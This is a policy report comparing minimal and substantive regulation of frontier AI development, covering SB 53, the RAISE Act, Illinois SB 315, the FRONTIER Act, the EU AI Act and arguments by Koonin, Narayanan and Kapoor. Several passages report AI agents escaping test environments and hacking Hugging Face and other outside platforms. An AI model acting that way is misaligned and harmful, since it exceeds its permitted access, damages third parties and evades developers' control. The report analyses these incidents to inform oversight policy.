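# Minimal or substantive oversight of advanced AI development: what level of regulation the evidence supports

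## What oversight of AI development covers, and the law as of December 2026

Oversight of advanced AI development is supervision by governments or outside bodies of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It covers how these companies train a model, test it, secure it, use it internally and decide whether to release it. Governments disagree about how strict the supervision should be. Most rely on ordinary law, voluntary promises and published safety documents. Illinois also requires outside audits, and legislators elsewhere have proposed emergency shutdown powers and outright bans.

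This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single model can draft a contract, write software or plan an experiment. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A developer trains a model by passing vast quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called the model weights, until the network predicts the data well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Anyone who copies the trained weights has a copy of the model. Several US laws count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations in total. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and five to ten American firms make them.

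### Why development raises questions of its own

When a hospital uses a model to read scans, or an employer uses one to sort applicants, it creates a risk to particular people in a particular setting. A medical regulator or an employment court can examine whether the tool is fit for that purpose. They can't make the same assessment during training, because no one has bought the model for a particular use yet and even the developer may not know what it can do.

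Several of the harms that worry legislators can nevertheless occur at this stage. A foreign intelligence service can steal the weights. A model under test can escape its test environment and attack other people's computers. A company can also use an unreleased model to help design its successor, and outsiders may not learn what the new system can do until it is finished. If models did that work without human input, the industry would call it recursive self-improvement.

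Some of this has happened. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) hacked the technology company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* links several of the bills in Congress to that attack.

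Lawyers distinguish development (training a model and using it internally) from deployment (making it available to others). A law that first applies at deployment does not cover a model's theft or escape during testing.

### Regulating the use, the model or the company

Rules on use bind those who use AI, such as hospitals and employers. Their appeal is that they leave developers free to experiment, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the rules do this. They argue that such rules can burden development as much as direct regulation, or more, because every customer bears compliance costs and some therefore decide not to adopt the technology. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill.

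Rules on the model apply based on a technical property, in practice the amount of computation used to train it. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations and, after amendment, also required a training cost of at least $100 million. No research finding ties that amount of computation to catastrophic risk. Supporters meant the threshold as a rough way of covering the next generation of models.

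Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often uses rough proxies, but they think the computation threshold is becoming a worse one. Their main example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that, once trained, gave better answers when it used more computation on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. It is also unclear whether to count the computation used to produce artificial training data, to restart a failed training run from an earlier point, or to keep training a model after release. Two states could count these differently, and a company could reduce its training to stay under the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold starts to catch models that are no longer anywhere near the frontier.

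They propose regulating the company instead, as American law already does with banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. Whether the law applied to a firm would depend on its yearly spending on AI research or computing. The firm's duties could then include matters not tied to a single model, such as protecting algorithmic secrets or watching for sabotage by insiders. The proposal specifies which companies to regulate but deliberately leaves open how strict the rules should be.

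A spending threshold also has a gap, because it would miss a small firm that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. That gap is probably narrow while frontier development costs billions. Recent legislation combines the two approaches, using a computing threshold to decide which models are covered and revenue or spending to decide which companies carry the heavier duties.

### Six grades of oversight

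Whichever target a legislature chooses, it still has to decide how far the state should go. The possibilities form a scale.

| Grade | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary law and liability only | A lawsuit over damage done by a developer's AI agents |
| 1 | Voluntary commitments and testing | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| 2 | Mandatory disclosure and incident reporting | California's SB 53 |
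| 3 | Mandatory outside audit | Illinois SB 315 |
| 4 | Licence or approval before training or release | Approval of a new medicine before sale |
| 5 | Prohibition or state monopoly | The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

Grades 0 to 2 make up minimal oversight, in which no outside party judges whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Grades 3 to 5 make up substantive oversight, in which an outside party judges the precautions and someone can require changes, withhold permission or stop the work.

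Existing law still applies at Grade 0. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to try to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Such a suit doesn't require an AI statute, but it does require damage that has already occurred.

The boundary between grades 2 and 3 is blurry because "audit" can mean two different things. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. An auditor can check whether the company followed its framework, or judge whether the framework is good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass a compliance check every year, so a law that provides only for compliance checks barely qualifies for grade 3, and a strict reader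 would leave it in grade 2.

Facility measures, such as guarded buildings or isolated computer networks for training and testing, can appear in several grades of oversight and do not have a separate grade. A company may promise them voluntarily or describe them in a published framework, an auditor may inspect them, and a regulator may make them a condition of a licence.

### The law in force

The US federal government is at grade 1. It came close to stricter oversight in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the White House considered reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of models going out only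 "after they've been proven safe", which would have been grade 4. The executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary framework instead of a licence requirement. Participating companies give the government access to their models before deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, has access agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

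It is hard to establish from outside how the voluntary process works in practice, because many of its details remain confidential. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026), which reported this, described the process as new and said it could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. The US government has also acted abruptly under older powers. On 12 June, according to CSIS, an export control directive cut off access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, for everyone who is not a US citizen.

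The White House accord of September 2026 is also grade 1. President Trump signed it with Elon Musk of xAI and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) says the accord consists mainly of voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors to assess safety, and leaves open the possibility of later regulation. The provision for external auditors does not make it grade 3, because a company can legally decline to hire one.

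Binding rules in the United States come from the states. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, is the model for most of the others. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from specified causes such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

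Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must notify the authorities within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The statute also protects whistleblowers, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to it every year (Governor of California, 2025).

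SB 53 is at grade 2 because it does not require anyone outside the company to find the framework adequate. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written while the bill was pending, called its approach "very light-touch". In July 2025 the legislature added a requirement that developers retain an outside evaluator, but removed it before passing the bill. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one.

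New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrowed in the same way. The first version required developers to undergo outside evaluation, but the signed text dropped this requirement after fierce opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. CSIS notes that it lacks the whistleblower protections common elsewhere. It is also grade 2.

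Illinois's SB 315, which the state approved in 2026, has the same basic structure as the other two state laws, but it is the only one of the three that requires outside audits. The audits start in 2028, so nobody will have experience of them for more than a year.

The federal government has tried to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on them, but in December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the executive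 measures is a statute, and SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 remain law.

The European Union's AI Act is harder to classify. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less. The Act also covers a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. These rules do not require approval before release, and the Act's text does not require third-party evaluation.

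Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The routine duties are those of grade 2, but the reserve powers meet the definition of substantive oversight when the Commission uses them. The Act applies to companies through the models they place on the European market, so it is weaker for models that a developer only uses in-house.

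Britain, which held the first AI safety summit in 2023, remains at grade 1. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) reports that ministers have no statutory power to obtain access to models, and that the country has no mandatory incident reporting, no controls on training or internal deployment, and no power to stop a dangerous system.

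### The bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It sorts developers into three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

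| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours where there is imminent danger to life |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | A published safety framework; registration; a yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
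| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization, with a report at least every six months |

The bill thus provides for both kinds of audit. For a large developer, the auditor checks compliance with the company's own framework. For a very large one, the independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses, judges whether the framework and the precautions are adequate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats precautions as adequate when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of each. This is an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

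Violating the reporting or audit duties would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill's strongest power would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

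For the largest companies, this is grade 3 with an emergency brake. Large developers would need a current registration to train or operate a frontier model, but to register they would only have to state who owns the company and whom to contact, and pay a fee. The bill falls short of grade 4 because officials could not refuse registration on safety grounds, as they could a licence.

The bill's rules for changing its thresholds bear on Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint. The new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would run the system, could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

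As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, a provision aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not published the full text.

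No vote is expected on the July version. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump will still have the power to veto bills. As of 4 December, AP found no consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill or on whether federal law should displace state law.

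Other proposals are higher on the scale. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, which combines grade 5 for one class of system with a temporary halt for others. The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would require developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026, concluded that the kill switch had lost traction since SB 1047, but it was back in a federal bill by July.

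### California's recommendations of 18 November

California is also considering outside audits again. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that prepare for them. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November his administration recommended making such oversight compulsory. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

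According to CalMatters, California would license the verification organizations and could revoke a licence for lack of independence or expertise. Officials might assign auditors to companies, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let each company hire its own. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would have to show that they can shut a model down. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, adds that the state could use its own shutdown power only when there is an imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain.

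The most unusual recommendation, on automated research, would give California authority to cap the use of AI to build more capable AI and require developers to disclose how much computing they devote to it. The state would hold the power to impose a cap in reserve. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page that calls for an immediate cap, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Together, the recommendations amount to grade 3 with emergency powers, plus the means to go further on automated research.

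None of them is law. Newsom wanted the legislature to act within 30 days, before he leaves office. But the new legislature meets on 7 December only for an organizing session of about two hours, then adjourns until 4 January, the day his successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told CapRadio he thought a special session in December was unlikely.

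On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start administrative work before any bill passes, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. Becerra has called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

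## The case for minimal oversight

Some supporters of minimal oversight doubt that AI is dangerous, while others accept the danger but doubt that regulating developers would reduce it. A serious accident should make the first group reconsider, but the second could argue that the proposed rules would not have prevented it.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is close to the first position. According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, he rejects the idea that the next few years are especially critical and avoids questions about whether models might have capabilities that matter for national security. Transformer considers that view untenable now that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Cyber have arrived. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the second position. It argues that the West can't safely slow its defences while adversaries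 improve their attacks, precisely because AI is so unlike earlier technologies.

### Koonin's three constraints

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Steven Koonin also accepts the danger. Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, does not object to rules on how lenders, hospitals or police forces use AI. But he sees three obstacles to controlling the training of ever more capable models: verification, national self-interest and the breadth of AI's benefits.

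Koonin begins his discussion of verification with nuclear weapons. A country that wants them needs large plants and rare materials, which satellites and air sampling can detect and inspectors can count. Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded inspection for a time, but inspectors had plants and materials to look for. Biological weapons are harder to detect, though companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a government that vaccinates its own people against an unusual agent reveals its intentions. Koonin argues that AI training leaves no such trace, because the methods are published, the chips are on sale, and a data centre that trains a model looks much like one that forecasts the weather.

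He overstates this for frontier models. His example of an undetectable project is training a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers on rented computers, for which he says a credit card and a cloud account are enough. A frontier system costs far more than a credit card can cover, and a project of that size would be harder to disguise as weather forecasting. The premise would be false if outsiders could reliably tell a frontier training run from other heavy computing, perhaps from its electricity use or from records of who holds the chips. It would be stronger if small groups kept matching the frontier on modest budgets.

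Koonin's second constraint is that states keep agreements while compliance is easy and abandon them when it becomes burdensome. He cites the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, which achieved far less than they aimed to. With an AI treaty, states would have a military motive to abandon it as well as an economic one. Outsiders could see whether a democracy complied but would have to take an authoritarian state's word for it, so the treaty would mainly bind the countries that worry Koonin least.

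He concedes that pressure from the United States and its allies slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, so he is claiming only that restraint erodes, not that it never works. He also treats restraint as a sacrifice, but a government that feared losing control of its own systems would have a selfish reason to slow down, whatever its rivals did. His claim would be weakened if a leading AI power accepted a burdensome limit and kept to it after a rival gained ground.

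The third constraint is political. Giving up nuclear weapons took away little that most countries' citizens would notice, but giving up more capable AI could mean slower drug discovery, worse weather forecasts and lower crop yields. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to resist. He thinks public hostility to AI won't offset this resistance, because people mostly object to uses such as hiring and policing.

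But broad benefits have not always protected a technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite the backlash over local safety that severely limited the use of nuclear power in many countries. Koonin's prediction would be wrong if a legislature kept a costly limit on AI development through several elections.

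### Does "no global control" rule out domestic approval?

Koonin's own proposal goes well beyond leaving companies alone. He would require AI developers operating in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety test results and incidents, which a designated government body could read in confidence. He also sees merit in supervision modelled on bank examiners, including "the ability to require mitigations before problems become public crises". An examiner with that power exercises substantive oversight, so Koonin's proposal partly falls under grade 3. He worries that the record-keeping could become paperwork that satisfies the law without improving anything.

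He would also have the government protect infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, secure model weights and fund interpretability research, which tries to establish what a model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Internationally, the government would seek narrow agreements where the harm is severe and there is little legitimate use. He suggests covering weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces.

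Koonin opposes requiring approval for AI models before release. He objects that approval "implies the ability to stop something", and no national regulator can stop AI development worldwide. But an American regulator could stop an American company from releasing a particular model. The United States requires approval for medicines even though it does not control drug laboratories in other countries.

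The agents that hacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, so requiring domestic approval could help prevent that sort of accident without a treaty. It would do much less about a hostile state or a criminal with a foreign model, and it could make matters worse if it held back American defences.

Koonin can therefore get from "no global control" to "no domestic approval" only if approval would make American firms lose their lead or drive them abroad. He asserts that it would do both. He says banks can't easily leave because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI developer could move, spread its work across countries or publish its models. But a developer that disliked Koonin's examiner could do the same. Whether a company leaves depends on how burdensome a rule is and how much the company would lose by leaving, and approval is only one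 of the rules that could be too burdensome.

His premises are also in tension, because the American lead he wants to preserve matters little if anyone with a credit card can compete. If the lead is worth preserving, a small number of companies hold it, and American law can reach them.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology that will change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take time to rearrange their work around it. They exclude military AI from the argument. They advise building resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm, and rejecting "nonproliferation", by which they mean limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They count licences to build or distribute models as nonproliferation, so their advice directly conflicts with grade 4.

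Advocates of minimal oversight argue, in part, that restricting models is a poor way to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. If its developer makes it refuse, honest users lose a useful tool, while the fraudster can break the job into harmless-looking steps. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message. The equivalent defences against biological weapons are screening DNA orders and controlling access to dangerous materials. Defenders can also use AI, as Google has done to find flaws in open-source software, and restrictions on capable models might prevent this.

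They are more sceptical about catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. They call this risk speculative because nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also expect organisations to catch bad behaviour early. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before giving it important work.

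That safeguard depends on customers deciding how far to trust a product. The escapes from test environments cited by California's governor happened before customers could make that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these were incidents, not catastrophes, and that companies learn from early failures. That reply would be much weaker if serious escapes continued after companies had tried to fix the problem.

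*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that licensing frontier models would delay a dangerous capability only briefly unless the government also restricted downloadable models and paid access. It estimates that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. The paper asks supporters of licensing to say where they would stop, and it recalls how far US officials once went to control encryption. The government limited its export, proposed guaranteeing itself access to encrypted data, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

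Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. Even a few months can be useful if someone uses them to repair software. They also admit that the government's record on resilience is underwhelming, and that schools, hospitals and power grids still lack protection. A government that rejects licences in favour of resilience gets the protection of neither unless it funds resilience.

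They say their case would weaken if new models helped attackers more than defenders, or if organisations rapidly adopted AI for consequential work without regulation. They had not seen such adoption when they wrote in 2025. Their point about delay would also weaken if downloadable models fell years behind the most advanced ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a separate objection about legitimacy, that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude, and there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate one. This is a good reason to distrust a law that depends on a particular estimate, but it does not settle what to do under uncertainty, since government inaction may expose people to a risk they never agreed to bear.

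Their position still allows a good deal of regulation. They support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and their 2026 essay includes auditing among the measures that both sides of the debate accept. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, adds that the argument doesn't extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

### Rules written too early

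Legislators who don't yet understand how a hazard arises may require the wrong tests, and statutes are slow to change. Companies then spend money passing those tests while the real problem develops elsewhere. Koonin thinks requiring safety tests before release is likely to fail because the risks are too varied, the uses are too flexible and the technology changes too quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor give examples from rules on how AI is used. A law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", although some systems decide claims and others only convert scanned pages into text. A law that distinguishes only between full automation and everything else would give companies little reason to develop better forms of human supervision. At the frontier, the best example is the computing threshold, which capable models such as o1-mini can fall below.

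The argument is strongest against technical tests written into a statute. A legislature can avoid some of the problem by requiring developers to justify their precautions and letting a regulator revise what counts as adequate. That flexibility leaves companies unsure what the regulator will ask for next year.

Each generation of models brings new capabilities, so the hazards may never be understood well enough to satisfy someone who wants the science settled before governments regulate. Some of the missing knowledge also depends on regulation, since outsiders learn about many failures only if companies have to report them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and favour policies designed to gather evidence.

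The argument would be weaker if tests chosen early kept identifying the models that later caused trouble, and stronger if regulators kept requiring tests that independent researchers considered obsolete.

### Burdens that favour large companies

Compliance has fixed costs. A company with billions in revenue can employ lawyers and wait months for an assessor, while a start-up may run out of money. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, made this case against parts of the FRONTIER Act in September 2026. The newsletter compared the bill's system of licensed assessors to bridge inspection in a city where three firms are qualified, an appointment takes nine months and a rejected engineer never learns why.

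A related complaint is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Established developers know the subject best and can persuade officials to treat their own methods as the only responsible ones. Amuse on X reports that OpenAI's lobbyists backed provisions of the bill, and that Vice President JD Vance was uneasy that frontier companies were asking for regulation. It also cites a 2025 study for the libertarian Cato Institute in which Joshua Levine identified audits and impact assessments as likely places for capture to occur.

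A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of its motive. OpenAI might want to keep out competitors, but it might also believe the danger is real or prefer one federal law to several state laws. The FRONTIER Act would not require the start-up in the newsletter's example to use a licensed assessor, because that requirement applies only to the bill's top tier, as the newsletter acknowledges. The cost would therefore fall first on the incumbents.

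A shortage of assessors could still hurt a company growing towards the threshold. The newsletter proposes that Congress require published waiting times, written reasons for a rejection, and a right to take existing evidence to a different assessor. All three are ways to make audits fairer, and a supporter of substantive oversight could accept them.

Licensing makes this concern stronger because it could directly reduce the number of developers. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that many products would then depend on the same few models, so a single flaw would affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The argument that regulation protects incumbents would be weaker if new firms reached the frontier under strict rules, and stronger if compulsory audits were followed by long queues for assessors and a fall in the number of developers.

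### Existing law and liability

Fraud and computer hacking are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI, and a company whose carelessness injures someone can be sued. Supporters of minimal oversight argue that developers who expect to pay for the damage will take precautions without a regulator telling them to, and that they know their own systems better than any official does. Courts also have the advantage of judging harm that has actually happened.

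Customers may add to the pressure on companies to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and did well. Cruise took more risks and was about to close when they wrote, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they attribute much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its licence, so a regulator with the power to stop the work contributed to this outcome. They contrast this with social media, where the market has done less to make companies careful and researchers still dispute what harm recommendation systems cause.

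Liability works best when a victim can show who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay for it. The economist Steven Shavell set out such conditions formally, and a later section applies them to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention that liability is limited by uncertain causation and tends to discourage development.

California's suit against OpenAI is an early test of existing law. That law will look inadequate if the courts can't decide who is responsible for what an AI agent did, or if the damage from some future incident exceeds a developer's assets. But if the prospect of having to pay damages leads developers to strengthen their precautions, the case for relying on existing law improves.

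### The US administration's position

The administration sets out its position mainly in the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. The framework asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but they could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

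States also could not penalise a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that existing law deters harm, because a developer whose model helped a criminal would have less to fear from a state and so less reason to prevent the next case.

In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. Much of the order is about resilience. It sets up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This instruction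 is clear enough when a criminal directs the AI, but less so when an agent breaks in without being told to.

In September the administration again chose partnership with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance, at the signing of the accord, praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

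Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that, besides the internal and external auditors, each company in the accord promises safety controls and an independent board committee to oversee them. The external auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, which leaves the company to decide what they are intended to do. The signatories call these steps critical whether or not the law requires them.

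On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have the board committees review compliance by the end of January. The administration has no legal means under the accord to enforce these dates, but it will have some evidence that voluntary oversight works if the companies meet them and correct what the auditors find.

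## The case for substantive oversight

Even if every signatory of the White House accord met its deadlines, each company would still decide how safe its own models need to be. Supporters of substantive oversight want someone outside the company to make that decision.

A developer's mistake can injure people who never used its product. The developer knows more about its models than any official or customer who might want to check them. A company that delays a release for more testing loses ground to rivals that don't. Some mistakes can't be undone, because nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are on the internet.

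Many industries have only one of these problems and manage with mild rules. For example, a factory that damages a neighbour's roof can pay for a new one, and published accounts give investors some protection against managers who know more than they do. Supporters of substantive oversight argue that AI needs stricter rules because the problems occur together. Compensation is little use if the harm can't be undone or costs more than the company is worth. A published safety framework does little good if readers can't check its claims or make the company fix the gaps.

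Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They warned that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model they have released, and that capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement, possibly through licences. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went further in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024). They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of the most capable models and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared. Developers would have to show that their plans kept the risks acceptable.

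### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

Both papers relied mainly on what future models might do, but by 2026 people inside the companies were basing the case for oversight on models they already had. According to Semafor, Anthropic said in June that its models were increasingly able to design their own successors and that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

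An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories mainly ask for the means to slow down, which is a smaller demand than a slowdown. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools, which they say the world lacks.

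Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the problem facing a company that wants to slow down to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If one slows, the other can gain customers by racing, and if one races, the other falls behind unless it races too. Each therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race even though they would prefer to slow down together. A law that binds both would let them do so.

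The companies may not be in quite that position. If their leaders are frightened enough of losing control of their own models, each may be willing to slow down as long as the other does. Each then most needs proof that the other is keeping its word, and penalties matter less.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes such proof the first step of a three-step plan. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Amodei acknowledges that some cooperation between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, probably because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit output.

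He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed him what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and the attack itself did little economic harm.

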